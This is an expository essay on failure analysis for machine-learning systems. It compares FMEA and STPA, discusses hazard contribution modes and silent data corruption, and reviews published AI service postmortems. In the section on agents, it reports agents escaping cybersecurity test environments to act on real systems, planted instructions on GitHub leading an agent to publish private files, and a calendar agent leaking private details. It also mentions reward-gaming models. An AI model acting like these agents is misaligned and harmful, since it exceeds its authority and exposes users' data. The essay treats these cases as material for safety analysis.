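The lack of a rule defining a pedestrian may matter less than it seems, because people can look at a picture and see that the detector missed a pedestrian without being able to define one. Salay and Czarnecki remark that someone who inspects a trained pedestrian classifier could recognise "bad logic" without a specification, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. That would require a model whose workings people can read, which a neural network is not. For an FMEA, the team needs to know that "no box delivered for a pedestrian" is a failure, which is clear without a general rule. Borderline cases, such as a person half hidden behind a van, are a minority.

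FMEA also has no column for recording whether something was broken. An analyst can write "model separates people poorly from backgrounds of similar brightness" as the cause and fill in the rest of the row as usual. Avižienis and colleagues' definition of a fault is broad enough to include this, since it covers whatever someone judges to be the cause. Skoglund and colleagues list FMEA among the existing techniques that engineers can reuse or improve for AI systems.

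Their case study of a trained model that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery further supports the 2017 argument. Skoglund and colleagues treat the model as a sensor with the failure modes that ISO 26262 already lists for sensors: a signal out of range, a constant offset, a signal stuck at one value and an oscillating signal. In their analysis, the quality of the training data and whether the data still match road conditions can contribute to these failure modes, so machine learning adds new causes of failure here but no new failure modes.

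The battery is an easier case than the pedestrian, though. Charge is a physical quantity, so every estimate has a correct number. A simple conventional program can also monitor the voltage and temperature and block a dangerous estimate. Skoglund and colleagues warn that such a monitor exempts the model from safety requirements only if it can step in for all the model's failure modes. For pedestrian detection, the monitor would have to catch every missed pedestrian, so it would need to recognise pedestrians itself.

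Conventional software can also be wrong without a programming fault, because its requirements can be incomplete. Suppose the speed program is required only to convert wheel speed to km/h. If the wheels lock on ice, the car can slide at 60 km/h while the program reports zero, which is correct under its specification. The code contains no mistake, but the car is still in danger. ISO 21448 applies to such a case whether or not the car contains a trained model.

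### The difference that remains

These replies refute the strongest version of the no-fault view, which holds that failure analysis has nothing to analyze. Three practical differences from conventional software remain.

Once the engineers notice the problem with ice, they can add a sentence to the specification requiring the code to report the satellite speed whenever the wheels turn much more slowly than that speed suggests. The sentence covers every icy road, and a reviewer can check the code against it. For the grey coat, they can add 5,000 pictures of people in front of similar backgrounds to the training data. That will probably help, but no one can deduce from the pictures that the model will detect the next person in a grey coat, and retraining may change the scores of people whom the old model detected.

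Finding no fault in a machine-learning component also gives less assurance than finding none in conventional software. If reviewers showed that the speed program contained no fault and that its specification was complete, it could deliver a wrong speed only if the hardware or its inputs failed. The developers of the detector could confirm that the code, labels and training are all as intended and still expect it to miss some pedestrians, so they have to measure how many it misses.

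Finally, the causes listed in the cause column become matters of degree. The factor of 3.6 is either there or missing, but every model has an insufficiency to some degree, so "poor at low contrast" is little use to a team until somebody adds how poor, in what conditions, and how much would be acceptable. People can judge a single picture well only once it exists, but a team doing an FMEA during design has to think of the dusk scene beforehand.

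### An application from 2026

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and other engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026) describe a crash that could happen without any hardware or software malfunction. The car lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways, and an AI-based perception module decides whether it is on one. In their scenario, the car is on a similar road beside a motorway. The module places it on the motorway, so the car offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

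They analysed the scenario under both standards. ISO 26262 rates severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm). The scenario received a 2 on each scale, which puts it below the lowest safety grade, so ordinary quality management is enough. The severity and controllability ratings were the same under ISO 21448, but that standard requires a further assessment of the remaining risk whenever both ratings are above zero, a step that an analyst using only the older ISO 26262 would not have taken.

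Abbaspour and colleagues next drew a cause tree, a diagram that branches backwards from the collision into possible causes. One branch led to a problem in what the model had learned. For the sake of the example, they assumed that the risk was too high, and derived nine requirements for the module. Among other things, it must combine satellite positioning, camera and radar, and its accuracy may differ by at most 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. At least five times a second, it must calculate its confidence that the car is on a permitted road. If this confidence falls below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start to slow down. Several requirements concern sensors that drift or stop sending data, so the analysts ended up treating faults and insufficiencies together.

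The numbers are a proof of concept, and not all of them are consistent. One requirement is at least 99% correct classifications and at most one false classification in ten hours. If each of the five updates per second counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, so the first limit allows 1,800 false classifications where the second allows one. Even the stricter limit is not enough, without further protection, to meet the target of one undesired event per million kilometres that Abbaspour and colleagues mention as a possibility for the whole function. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so at most one in 1,000 false classifications may lead to an undesired event.

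If tests show that the risk exceeds the target, the team tightens the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and tests again. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend FMEA, among other methods, for analysing the model, and also mention a bottom-up "functional insufficiency effect analysis". For the emergency brake, a row in such an analysis could list the detector's weakness at low contrast, dusk and grey clothing as the trigger, and late braking as the effect. The team might then add a radar or lower the speed at dusk, and could leave the model's weights unchanged.

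## The view that harm can arise without any wrong output

In the case of the grey coat, the detector gave a wrong output although nothing was broken. Some safety engineers go further and argue that a system can cause harm even when every component's output is right. If so, an analyst who only asks how each component could fail will miss some of the danger, whether or not any component contains a trained model.

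The emergency brake could cause such an accident. Its designers have the brake controller act only after it receives a box for the same person in five pictures in a row, so that the car doesn't brake for stray false alarms. The camera takes ten pictures a second. A pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop. The car covers 8 metres in the 0.4 seconds between the first picture and the fifth, so it stops 7 metres short of the pedestrian.

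Now suppose a lamp post hides the pedestrian in the fifth picture. The detector correctly returns no box, because no person is visible, and the controller starts counting again. It brakes at the tenth picture, with 22 metres left, and the car hits the pedestrian at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 22) ≈ 6.9 metres per second, or 25 km/h. The detector, the speed program and the controller all did what their designers specified.

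### Leveson's case

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed this position for conventional systems. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) place failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in a long tradition of understanding a system by taking it apart. The approach works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and do not affect each other through feedback loops. These assumptions held well enough for older electromechanical machines, but software allows far more interactions, and accidents now happen among components that "satisfy their requirements".

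One of their examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as the legs touched the ground. Sensors in the three legs detected touchdown, but they also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded in the air. According to the *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, the software accepted any signal that lasted for two readings in a row, and tests showed that most of the false signals did. The engines shut off 40 metres above the surface. Even from a standstill, a fall from that height in Martian gravity ends at √(2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 17 metres per second, or 62 km/h.

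Engineers knew the sensors did this. But NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) notes that neither the software requirements nor the test plans called for a check that the software could withstand such signals. Leveson therefore blames the design of the whole system rather than the failure of a part.

This is only the most probable explanation of the accident, because the lander sent no data during its descent. The case is also less clear-cut because, according to the testimony, the developers had intended the software to ignore early touchdown signals, but this part was "not properly implemented". Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the official investigation named inadequate software design and testing as the underlying cause. A forgotten requirement is itself a fault under Avižienis and colleagues' broad definition. Still, an engineer who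 compared the software with its written requirements would have found no rule about the false signals.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines have to keep a system within certain limits, and an accident means their control was inadequate. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method built on this idea, starts from the harm and works down to the parts, unlike FMEA.

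For the emergency brake, the team would begin with the losses it wants to prevent, such as death or injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people and other vehicles. Keeping that distance then becomes a constraint that the design must enforce.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The brake controller commands the brakes, and the driver can override it. The detector and the speed program supply the feedback. The controller uses this feedback to build its process model, which is what it currently represents as true about the car and the road.

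The team then takes each command and asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Example for the command "brake" |
|---|---|
| Not given | Controller does not brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Given | Controller brakes hard for someone on the pavement while a lorry follows closely |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Controller brakes when less than the stopping distance is left |
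| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Controller releases the brake because a person who has fallen is now too close for the camera to see |

The last step in STPA is to identify causal scenarios, which explain why each unsafe action might happen. "Brakes too late" could result from the missing factor of 3.6 or from a grey coat at dusk, so STPA also covers faults and functional insufficiencies. It could also result from the lamp post, because one empty picture removes the pedestrian from the controller's process model. A better rule would be to brake when five of the last six pictures contain a box, because the car would then brake at the sixth picture and stop 5 metres short.

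*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the lander in the same way, and its explanation does not require deciding which component failed. The command to shut off the engines was unsafe because the craft was still in the air. The computer gave the command because vibration of the legs had produced false feedback, which led its process model to place the craft on the ground.

### Accurate outputs that contribute to a hazard

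Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) applied a similar idea to trained models in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. A hazard contribution mode is a way in which a model's output can help put the whole system into a hazardous state. The output is expected if it is in line with the requirements and with how the model performed in validation, and unexpected otherwise. It is also either accurate or in error, depending on how far it lies from a reference, which is the right label if there is one, or the highest-scoring action if the model learns from a reward.

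| Mode | Example from Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | Model measures the distance to lane markings that no longer apply |
| Expected with error | Model places the edge of the lane farther away than it is, and the car drifts out |
| Unexpected and accurate | Aircraft makes the turn with the highest reward, against the rules of the air |
| Unexpected with error | Detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

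The largest error that still counts as accurate can differ from the largest error the requirement allows and the largest that is safe. A distance estimate might count as accurate within 5 centimetres and meet its requirement within 20, while a narrow lane leaves room for an error of only 10. An estimate that is 15 centimetres off would then meet its requirement but still be unsafe.

The lane-keeping model was trained on no examples of temporary or removed markings. Suppose roadworks have shifted a 3.5-metre-wide lane 1 metre to the right, and the old lines are still faintly visible. The model detects the old lines and gives the distance to them correctly to the centimetre. A 1.9-metre-wide car has 0.8 metres to spare on each side when centred in its lane, so if it keeps to the middle of the old lane, it sticks out 20 centimetres into the lane to its left.

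Whether the model was wrong about which lines mark the lane depends on the reference used to judge it. It was wrong if the reference is the lane that now applies. But Smith and colleagues don't require the reference to come from a requirements specification, so the model can also be judged by the standard it was trained on. If its training never distinguished old lines from new ones, it did well by that standard.

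The aircraft example is harder to dismiss, because no label marks the output as wrong. An unmanned aircraft learns to avoid collisions by reinforcement learning, and in many encounters banking left avoids the collision and earns the highest reward. Then it meets a piloted aircraft head-on at close range. The rules of the air require both to bank right, so that they pass each other. If the unmanned aircraft banks left while the human pilot banks right, both move towards the same side and may collide. The model's developers left the rule out of the reward or trained it on too few head-on encounters, whereas the car that blinded its own sensors exploited a loophole. Smith and colleagues would correct both problems and add a monitor that can overrule the model in flight.

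They distinguish these modes from failure modes, which may be harmless. A hazard contribution mode is by definition not harmless, yet it can be an output that meets every requirement. They intend hazard contribution modes to be used alongside FMEA.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent is a model, usually a language model, that carries out a task in several steps by calling software tools. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, give the example of a maintenance assistant. It retrieves a repair procedure that a newer one has replaced, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Looked at in isolation, no component appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues sort the failures of such systems into four levels:

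1. Technical component: the model makes a wrong prediction or an unsupported claim, or a tool breaks.
2. Operational loop: each output looks plausible, but the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on outdated memory, skips a check or keeps retrying without end.
3. Conduct: the agent does something that it has no permission to do.
4. Network and governance: details get lost as agents hand work to each other, errors spread between them, or nobody supervises them properly.

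One incident can involve all four levels. In some cybersecurity tests, agents have escaped the test environment and affected real systems. Pan and colleagues describe an agent that finds an open network path (level 1), continues past the boundary of the test (level 2) and acts on systems without authorisation (level 3), while oversight of the test is weak (level 4).

The AI-FMEA table lists twelve failure modes and gives the level, typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. For "unsafe actions", the causes include ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions, and the warning signs include an attempted deletion. One control is a gate, independent of the agent, that every action must pass. The table has no ratings and no column for effects, so a team would have to add these for its own system.

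Checking actions one by one is not enough when the danger comes from their order. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing text are both ordinary steps for a coding agent. Pan and colleagues recommend a second monitor that compares the whole sequence of actions with the authorised task.

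They also warn against calculating a system's reliability from the reliability of its parts. Suppose two agents check the same work and each overlooks 2% of the mistakes. If their errors are independent, both overlook the same mistake 0.04% of the time. If they run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the figure could be as high as 2%.

### An STPA of a calendar agent

Doshi, Christian Kästner and colleagues adapted STPA to a calendar agent with tools for listing events, changing them and sending emails. In their example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease. It clashes with a work meeting, so the agent offers to move the meeting, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues and mentions the appointment. The tools work and the email is true, but it violates the user's privacy. An FMEA of the email tool would list messages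 that arrive late, at the wrong address or not at all, but would probably not include this one.

The researchers started from what people value. A leak of private information is a loss because the user values privacy, and late notice is a loss because the other attendees value prompt notice. The researchers derived two rules from these losses, both of which a program outside the agent could enforce. No email may contain information that should be kept private from its recipient, and one email to every attendee must directly follow each change to an event.

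They tested the rules on a formal model of the system using Alloy, a tool that checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The result applies only to the formal model, as they had planned but not yet built a program to enforce such rules on a running agent. It also depends on correct labels, since a private title mislabeled as public will pass the check.

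*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to the language-model tools that engineers have begun to use for hazard analysis. Some of the hazards, such as an unlogged call to the model or a report released with unresolved validation errors, can arise without the model giving a wrong answer.

### The reply that these outputs were incorrect

Salay and colleagues could accept all these cases and still claim that there is a single failure mode, since a component can fail while meeting its written specification. The brake controller should have braked sooner, the lander's engines should have stayed on, the aircraft should have turned right, and the email should not have mentioned the appointment. These outputs are all incorrect if "incorrect" means wrong for what the system needed.

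Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars that got stuck on Washington State ferries. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off, and the ferry's movement triggered it. An analyst can call this an incorrect output of the device, but as with reward gaming, the label is of little use, because it would not have led anyone to consider ferries.

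A wide definition also makes it somewhat arbitrary which component failed. In the lamp-post accident, one engineer could blame the controller for restarting its count, and another could blame the detector for not reporting that a person seen a moment ago is probably still there. In the GitHub case, the analyst can find an incorrect output only by treating the whole sequence as one output.

Leveson's argument does not show that machine learning needs its own kind of failure analysis. Her examples come from conventional systems, so if analysing components one by one is inadequate, it was already inadequate before machine learning. Smith and colleagues also say that their modes apply to software in general. But machine learning probably makes the problem more common, because interactions between components are harder to predict without explicit specifications, as Doshi and colleagues point out.

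### Using FMEA and STPA together

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. STPA is their own method, and other evidence is more mixed. When two researchers analysed a collision avoidance system for cars, much like the emergency brake, one found 21 hazards with FMEA and the other found 22 with STPA. Only 13 hazards were common to both. The two methods found about as many software hazards as each other and took about the same time. Each researcher used only one method, so some of the difference may be due to the researchers.

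*Beyond the ML Model* (2023) reports the results of applying both methods to a system that generates images from text. The same analyst led both analyses. For preparing the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often come from marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed that the team setting the requirements for the filters might deliver them too late for the product team to use. None of the researchers had ten years of experience in safety engineering, and they studied only one system.

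VDA includes both methods in its guidance for the car industry. *Beyond the ML Model* recommends starting with STPA, because it is often harder to change how the parts of a system interact than to change a part.

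## Ordinary software and hardware faults inside machine-learning systems

The 2017 argument starts from the point that some faults in neural networks are faults in the software or hardware that runs them. People who operate large ML systems often go further and say that most faults in those systems are of this kind. McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, a talk on running ML at Google, blamed the usual breakdowns on badly checked software releases, overloaded servers and unexpected interactions between systems. If that is right, engineers can deal with most faults by methods they already have, although an ordinary fault inside an ML system can look very much like a bad model.

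### One flipped bit

Suppose the pedestrian detector suddenly reports boxes all over an empty road. The cause could be a single wrong bit in the car's memory. A computer often stores a weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and 23 for a fraction f. For ordinary values the number is

±(1 + f) × 2^(e − 127)

For a weight of 0.5, f is 0 and e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the first of these eight bits flips, e becomes 11111110, or 254, and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, give the general rule for a 16-bit format with the same eight exponent bits. Flipping the top one multiplies the value by 2^128 if the bit was 0 and divides it by 2^128 if it was 1. Most other flips do much less:

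| Bit that flips in a weight of 0.5 | New weight |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10^−20 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.50000006 |

The network multiplies the weight by an input. If the input is 0.2, the product is about 3.4 × 10^37, which is far larger than every other term in the sum, so the boxes are likely to be nonsense. The flip has no effect on a picture for which that input is zero.

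The speed program is just as vulnerable. Its factor of 3.6 has the exponent 10000000, so a flip of the same top bit turns 3.6 into practically zero. The program would then report that the car is standing still, and the brake controller would calculate a braking distance of zero. The same fault can affect both components, and the usual protection for both is memory that stores extra bits for checking. The most common error-correcting codes used in such memory repair one wrong bit and detect two, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026).

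### Silent data corruption

Error-correcting codes protect stored numbers, but a chip can also calculate wrongly. When hardware produces a wrong result without a crash or an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about one in every 1,000 chips in Google's data centres silently corrupts data because of defects that the manufacturers' tests missed.

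They also checked accelerators, which are chips built for ML, that they knew were defective. While running training jobs, these chips produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one per chip every 1,100 hours. A training run on 16,000 unscreened chips would include about 16 defective ones. If each produced errors at the median rate, the run would have a wrong result roughly every three days.

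*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on a family of language models, describes hardware corruption in a real training run. The system repeated any training step whose metrics looked suspicious and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of the steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed hardware corruption. That is about one in 6,700 of all steps. The true share may be higher, because the system did not repeat steps that looked normal.

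Corrupted values often look normal. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) found that of 600 million corrupted values in the output of graphics processors (GPUs), only about 1% were infinite or "not a number", the values that software can most easily screen for.

Many wrong values are also harmless. Altenbernd and colleagues deliberately flipped bits while training a small language model on one GPU, far more often than real hardware does. When they varied the bit position, only flips in the exponent measurably changed the results. But a fault that has little effect at first can have a large effect later. In similar experiments, Xia and colleagues corrupted the numbers a language model uses to calculate how strongly to relate one word to another. The loss barely changed at first, but these faults left the largest deviation at the end of training. Faults elsewhere caused bigger jumps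 that faded.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained the same models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, instead of simulating faults. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the loss stayed similar while the weights drifted apart. When they trained finished models further, the loss spiked on some of the faulty machines, and in some cases this ruined the weights.

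These results complicate the 2017 argument. Salay and colleagues' example was a connection that changes in a finished network, where an engineer can restore the correct weights from a copy. When a chip miscalculates during training, the error enters the weights and therefore every copy of the model, so replacing the chip does not repair the model. Although the cause is an ordinary hardware fault, the developers have to train the model again from an earlier state, as they would after a fault in the training set.

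### Why engineers blame the software first

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Engineers there usually suspected the code first and sometimes spent weeks looking for a bug that did not exist. In one case they started ten training runs from the same saved state on the same machines. The loss spiked in the first two runs but not in the next two, then spiked again in several later runs, at different steps each time. A coding mistake would normally cause a spike at the same step in every run, so the engineers took the machines offline and looked for a defective GPU.

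The standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, because many errors occurred only with particular calculations and data. One GPU gave wrong results only for inputs within certain ranges. ByteDance now repeats the suspicious part of training with the original data on two groups of GPUs and looks for the first place where the results differ. By July 2026 the company had dealt with 40 incidents this way.

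In an FMEA, the occurrence of these faults is easier to estimate than that of a forgotten line of code, because chips come in large numbers and wear out, so a team can count how many go bad. Only a quarter of ByteDance's cases turned up in tests before the GPUs went into service, and 40% appeared after about a year. A car's computer is not a data-centre GPU, but its manufacturer can collect similar figures for the occurrence column. The detection column would need a poor rating, since Zheng and colleagues found nothing unusual in the temperatures, clock speeds or error counters of the defective GPUs.

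### Three bugs that looked like a worse model

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's language model Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model.

The routing bug began on 5 August, when some ordinary requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers that Anthropic was preparing for very long inputs. It first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got repeated poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least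 one message misrouted.

On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty configuration on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and choosing among the most likely. The faulty configuration occasionally caused the servers to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and code the model wrote might contain obvious syntax errors.

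The compiler bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Its software calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some steps to 32 bits. Probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008, for example, are different in 32 bits but round to the same 16-bit number, so two parts of the calculation could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround.

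In late August 2025, they rewrote this code, fixed the disagreement and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a worse fault. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely tokens. For certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, the compiled version of this method sometimes returned completely wrong results. The errors could depend on which operations ran just before, or on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

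None of the bugs produced an error message. Users saw worse answers than usual, which also happens when nothing is broken, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation in feedback. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause.

Anthropic's evaluations also missed the problem. The company blames noisy tests and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes, and it did not run its quality tests continuously on the systems that served users. Even if it had, a small bug would have been hard to notice. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those answers are wrong, the score drops to about 79.4%. The standard error is about 1.3 points, so a drop of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance.

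Users' reports of specific changes helped engineers a great deal in separating the causes. The engineers found the faulty configuration and reversed it on 2 September, and they now test for unexpected characters before each release. They were slow to connect the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change, but began correcting the routing on 4 September. They first observed the compiler bug in a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, and then noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern. To isolate the bug, they wrote a short program that triggered it on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They then switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens.

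No one had to retrain a model to fix these faults, which supports Salay and colleagues' first step, and the causes are much like those on McGlohon's list. Although the faults were entirely conventional, Anthropic took weeks to find them because it had no rule for what counts as a good answer. Engineers working on the speed program, by contrast, could have tested it against y = 3.6x and seen a wrong result at once.

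### Changes that are hard to classify

Users complained again in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes, only one of which was a coding mistake. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude therefore continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier changes, so it seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests had all missed the bug, and engineers needed more than a week to find it.

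The other two causes were deliberate changes. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, and reversed this after users objected. It had also added an instruction to the system prompt, a text that the model receives with each request. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, to 100 words in the final answer. Anthropic found no harm in several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a wider set of tests, and found that the instruction had lowered the score on one of them by 3%.

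It is not obvious which side of the 2017 division this instruction belongs on. It resembles a bad setting in a conventional program, because a person wrote it and an engineer can delete it in seconds without retraining anything. But although a reviewer can work out what "multiply by 3.6" will do by reading it, nobody could have worked out from the word limit that Claude would write worse code. That effect depends on what the model learned in training, so finding the fault takes experiments on the model.

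Sometimes there is no main fault to find. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a team spent a week investigating similar complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full time and found no single large cause. A bug in the code that restricts the choice of tokens made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex also became less accurate each time it replaced a long conversation with a summary to make room, and people had begun to use this feature more. That last cause is a limit of the system rather than a defect, like the detector's weakness at dusk.

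### Counts of outages by cause

The best-known count comes from *How ML Breaks*, in which Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined outages in one of Google's oldest and largest pipelines for continuously training models. They classified each outage as ML or non-ML, and also by whether it arose because the system depends on many machines working together. Most were not mainly about ML. McGlohon gives the figures as 30% "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". Some outages may fall into both groups, since each was classified both ways.

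O'Reilly's *Introduction*, a book chapter on running ML systems, reaches a similar conclusion but gives no numbers. The most common failures in training pipelines, such as missing data, wrong settings and a shortage of machines, are also common in pipelines without ML.

These counts describe systems that predate today's large language models and agents. Anthropic's two postmortems, which are more recent, list six causes in total, of which four were conventional faults in code or configuration and two were deliberate changes. None was a fault in training. But six causes from one company are a tiny sample, and both investigations began because quality had suddenly changed, so a weakness present since a model's release would not have prompted either one.

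The counts also cover whole systems, whereas Salay and colleagues' claim is about one component. Google's pipeline collects data, trains models and delivers them to the servers that use them, using mostly conventional code. The emergency brake's detector has frozen weights and runs on one computer, so a late data delivery cannot make it fail. Its mix of faults could therefore be quite different.

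### What an outage log leaves out

Faults get into an outage log when somebody notices them, and some are much easier to notice than others. OpenAI reports that a configuration update changed how requests were routed in a way that an internal service could not handle, and ChatGPT users got error messages and could not log in. In another OpenAI incident, a configuration change overloaded a shared service, and Codex rejected valid requests. Anthropic's routing bug was a similar mistake, but it caused no errors and ran for a month before engineers began to fix it.

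In *ML Outage Fable*, Underwood (2021) says that model quality is hard to monitor and that the public is often the first to detect an incident. Studies of failed jobs, such as Zhang and colleagues' 2020 study at Microsoft, also miss quality problems, because they don't count a job as failed if it finishes but produces a poor model. Counts of hardware faults have a similar gap. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's count of six interruptions from silent corruption in 54 days of training, and Zheng and colleagues put silent corruption's share of Meta's hardware failures at about 1.4%. Neither figure includes corruption that never interrupted training.

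An outage log can omit a fault that does far more harm than the conventional faults it lists. Suppose a fleet of cars passes a million pedestrians a day. In one year, the log lists ten outages, seven of them with conventional causes. In each of the seven, the detector stops working in 1% of the cars for an hour, and together they cause about 2,900 missed pedestrians. Meanwhile, missing labels in the training set have raised the detector's miss rate from 2% to 2.2% without anyone noticing. That fault causes 2,000 extra misses a day, or 730,000 in the year, but does not appear in the log.

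The silent fault in the example could instead be a conventional bug that shrinks pictures slightly too much, with exactly the same effect on the miss rate. So the gap in the logs does not prove that training faults cause most wrong outputs, and finding that most outages have conventional causes would not settle the question either way.

### Running the wrong outputs again

A better way to find out would be to start from the wrong outputs. ByteDance's engineers compared one group of GPUs with another, and Anthropic's compared TPUs with ordinary processors. Because the same calculation should give the same result each time, they could make these comparisons without knowing the right answer. Developers could do the same when a car misses a pedestrian, by running the same weights on the car's raw camera data with a computer and software they trust. If the model now detects the pedestrian, the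 fault was in the car's software or hardware.

Computers round after each addition, so working machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. A score of 0.4999 in the car and 0.5001 in a laboratory rerun therefore does not show that anything is broken. A rerun also cannot reveal a hardware fault that occurred during training, because it uses the same weights that the fault affected.

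Suppose the developers rerun 200 misses and six of them clearly disappear. Ordinary faults in running the model would account for 3% of the sample. The network still misses the other 194 pedestrians when the software and hardware work as intended, so the developers have to look for the reason in how they designed and trained it.

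## Faults of network topology, learning algorithm and training set

In the rerun, the network still misses 194 pedestrians on a computer that works properly. Some of these misses, like the one of the grey coat at dusk, may not result from a fault. For the others, Salay and colleagues say the fault could lie in the topology, the learning algorithm or the training set. A small calculation for each shows how such a fault leads to wrong outputs.

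### A missing activation function

Whether a person stands out from a wall depends partly on contrast. Let x₁ be 1 for a light coat and 0 for a dark one, and let x₂ be 1 for a light wall and 0 for a dark one. The person stands out when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR).

The developers want a network with two layers to learn this rule, but they leave out the activation function between the layers. The network then computes

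W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the two layers can do no more than one. Adding a constant to each layer doesn't help, because the constants also combine into one. Whatever the weights, the network's score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and it outputs "stands out" when the score is above zero.

The network can get three of the four cases right, but no choice of weights gets all four. In the two cases with contrast, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be above zero, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be too. In the two cases without contrast, b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be zero or less, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be zero or less, and this contradicts the first requirement.

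A small network gets all four XOR cases right when its activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is h₁ − 2h₂.

| Coat x₁ | Wall x₂ | Right answer | Without activation: is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 above zero? | With activation: h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
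| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

Training the faulty network produces no error message. If the loss is the squared difference from the right answer, it falls to 0.25 and stays there, because the best the network can do is output 0.5 every time. More pictures or longer training would not lower the loss.

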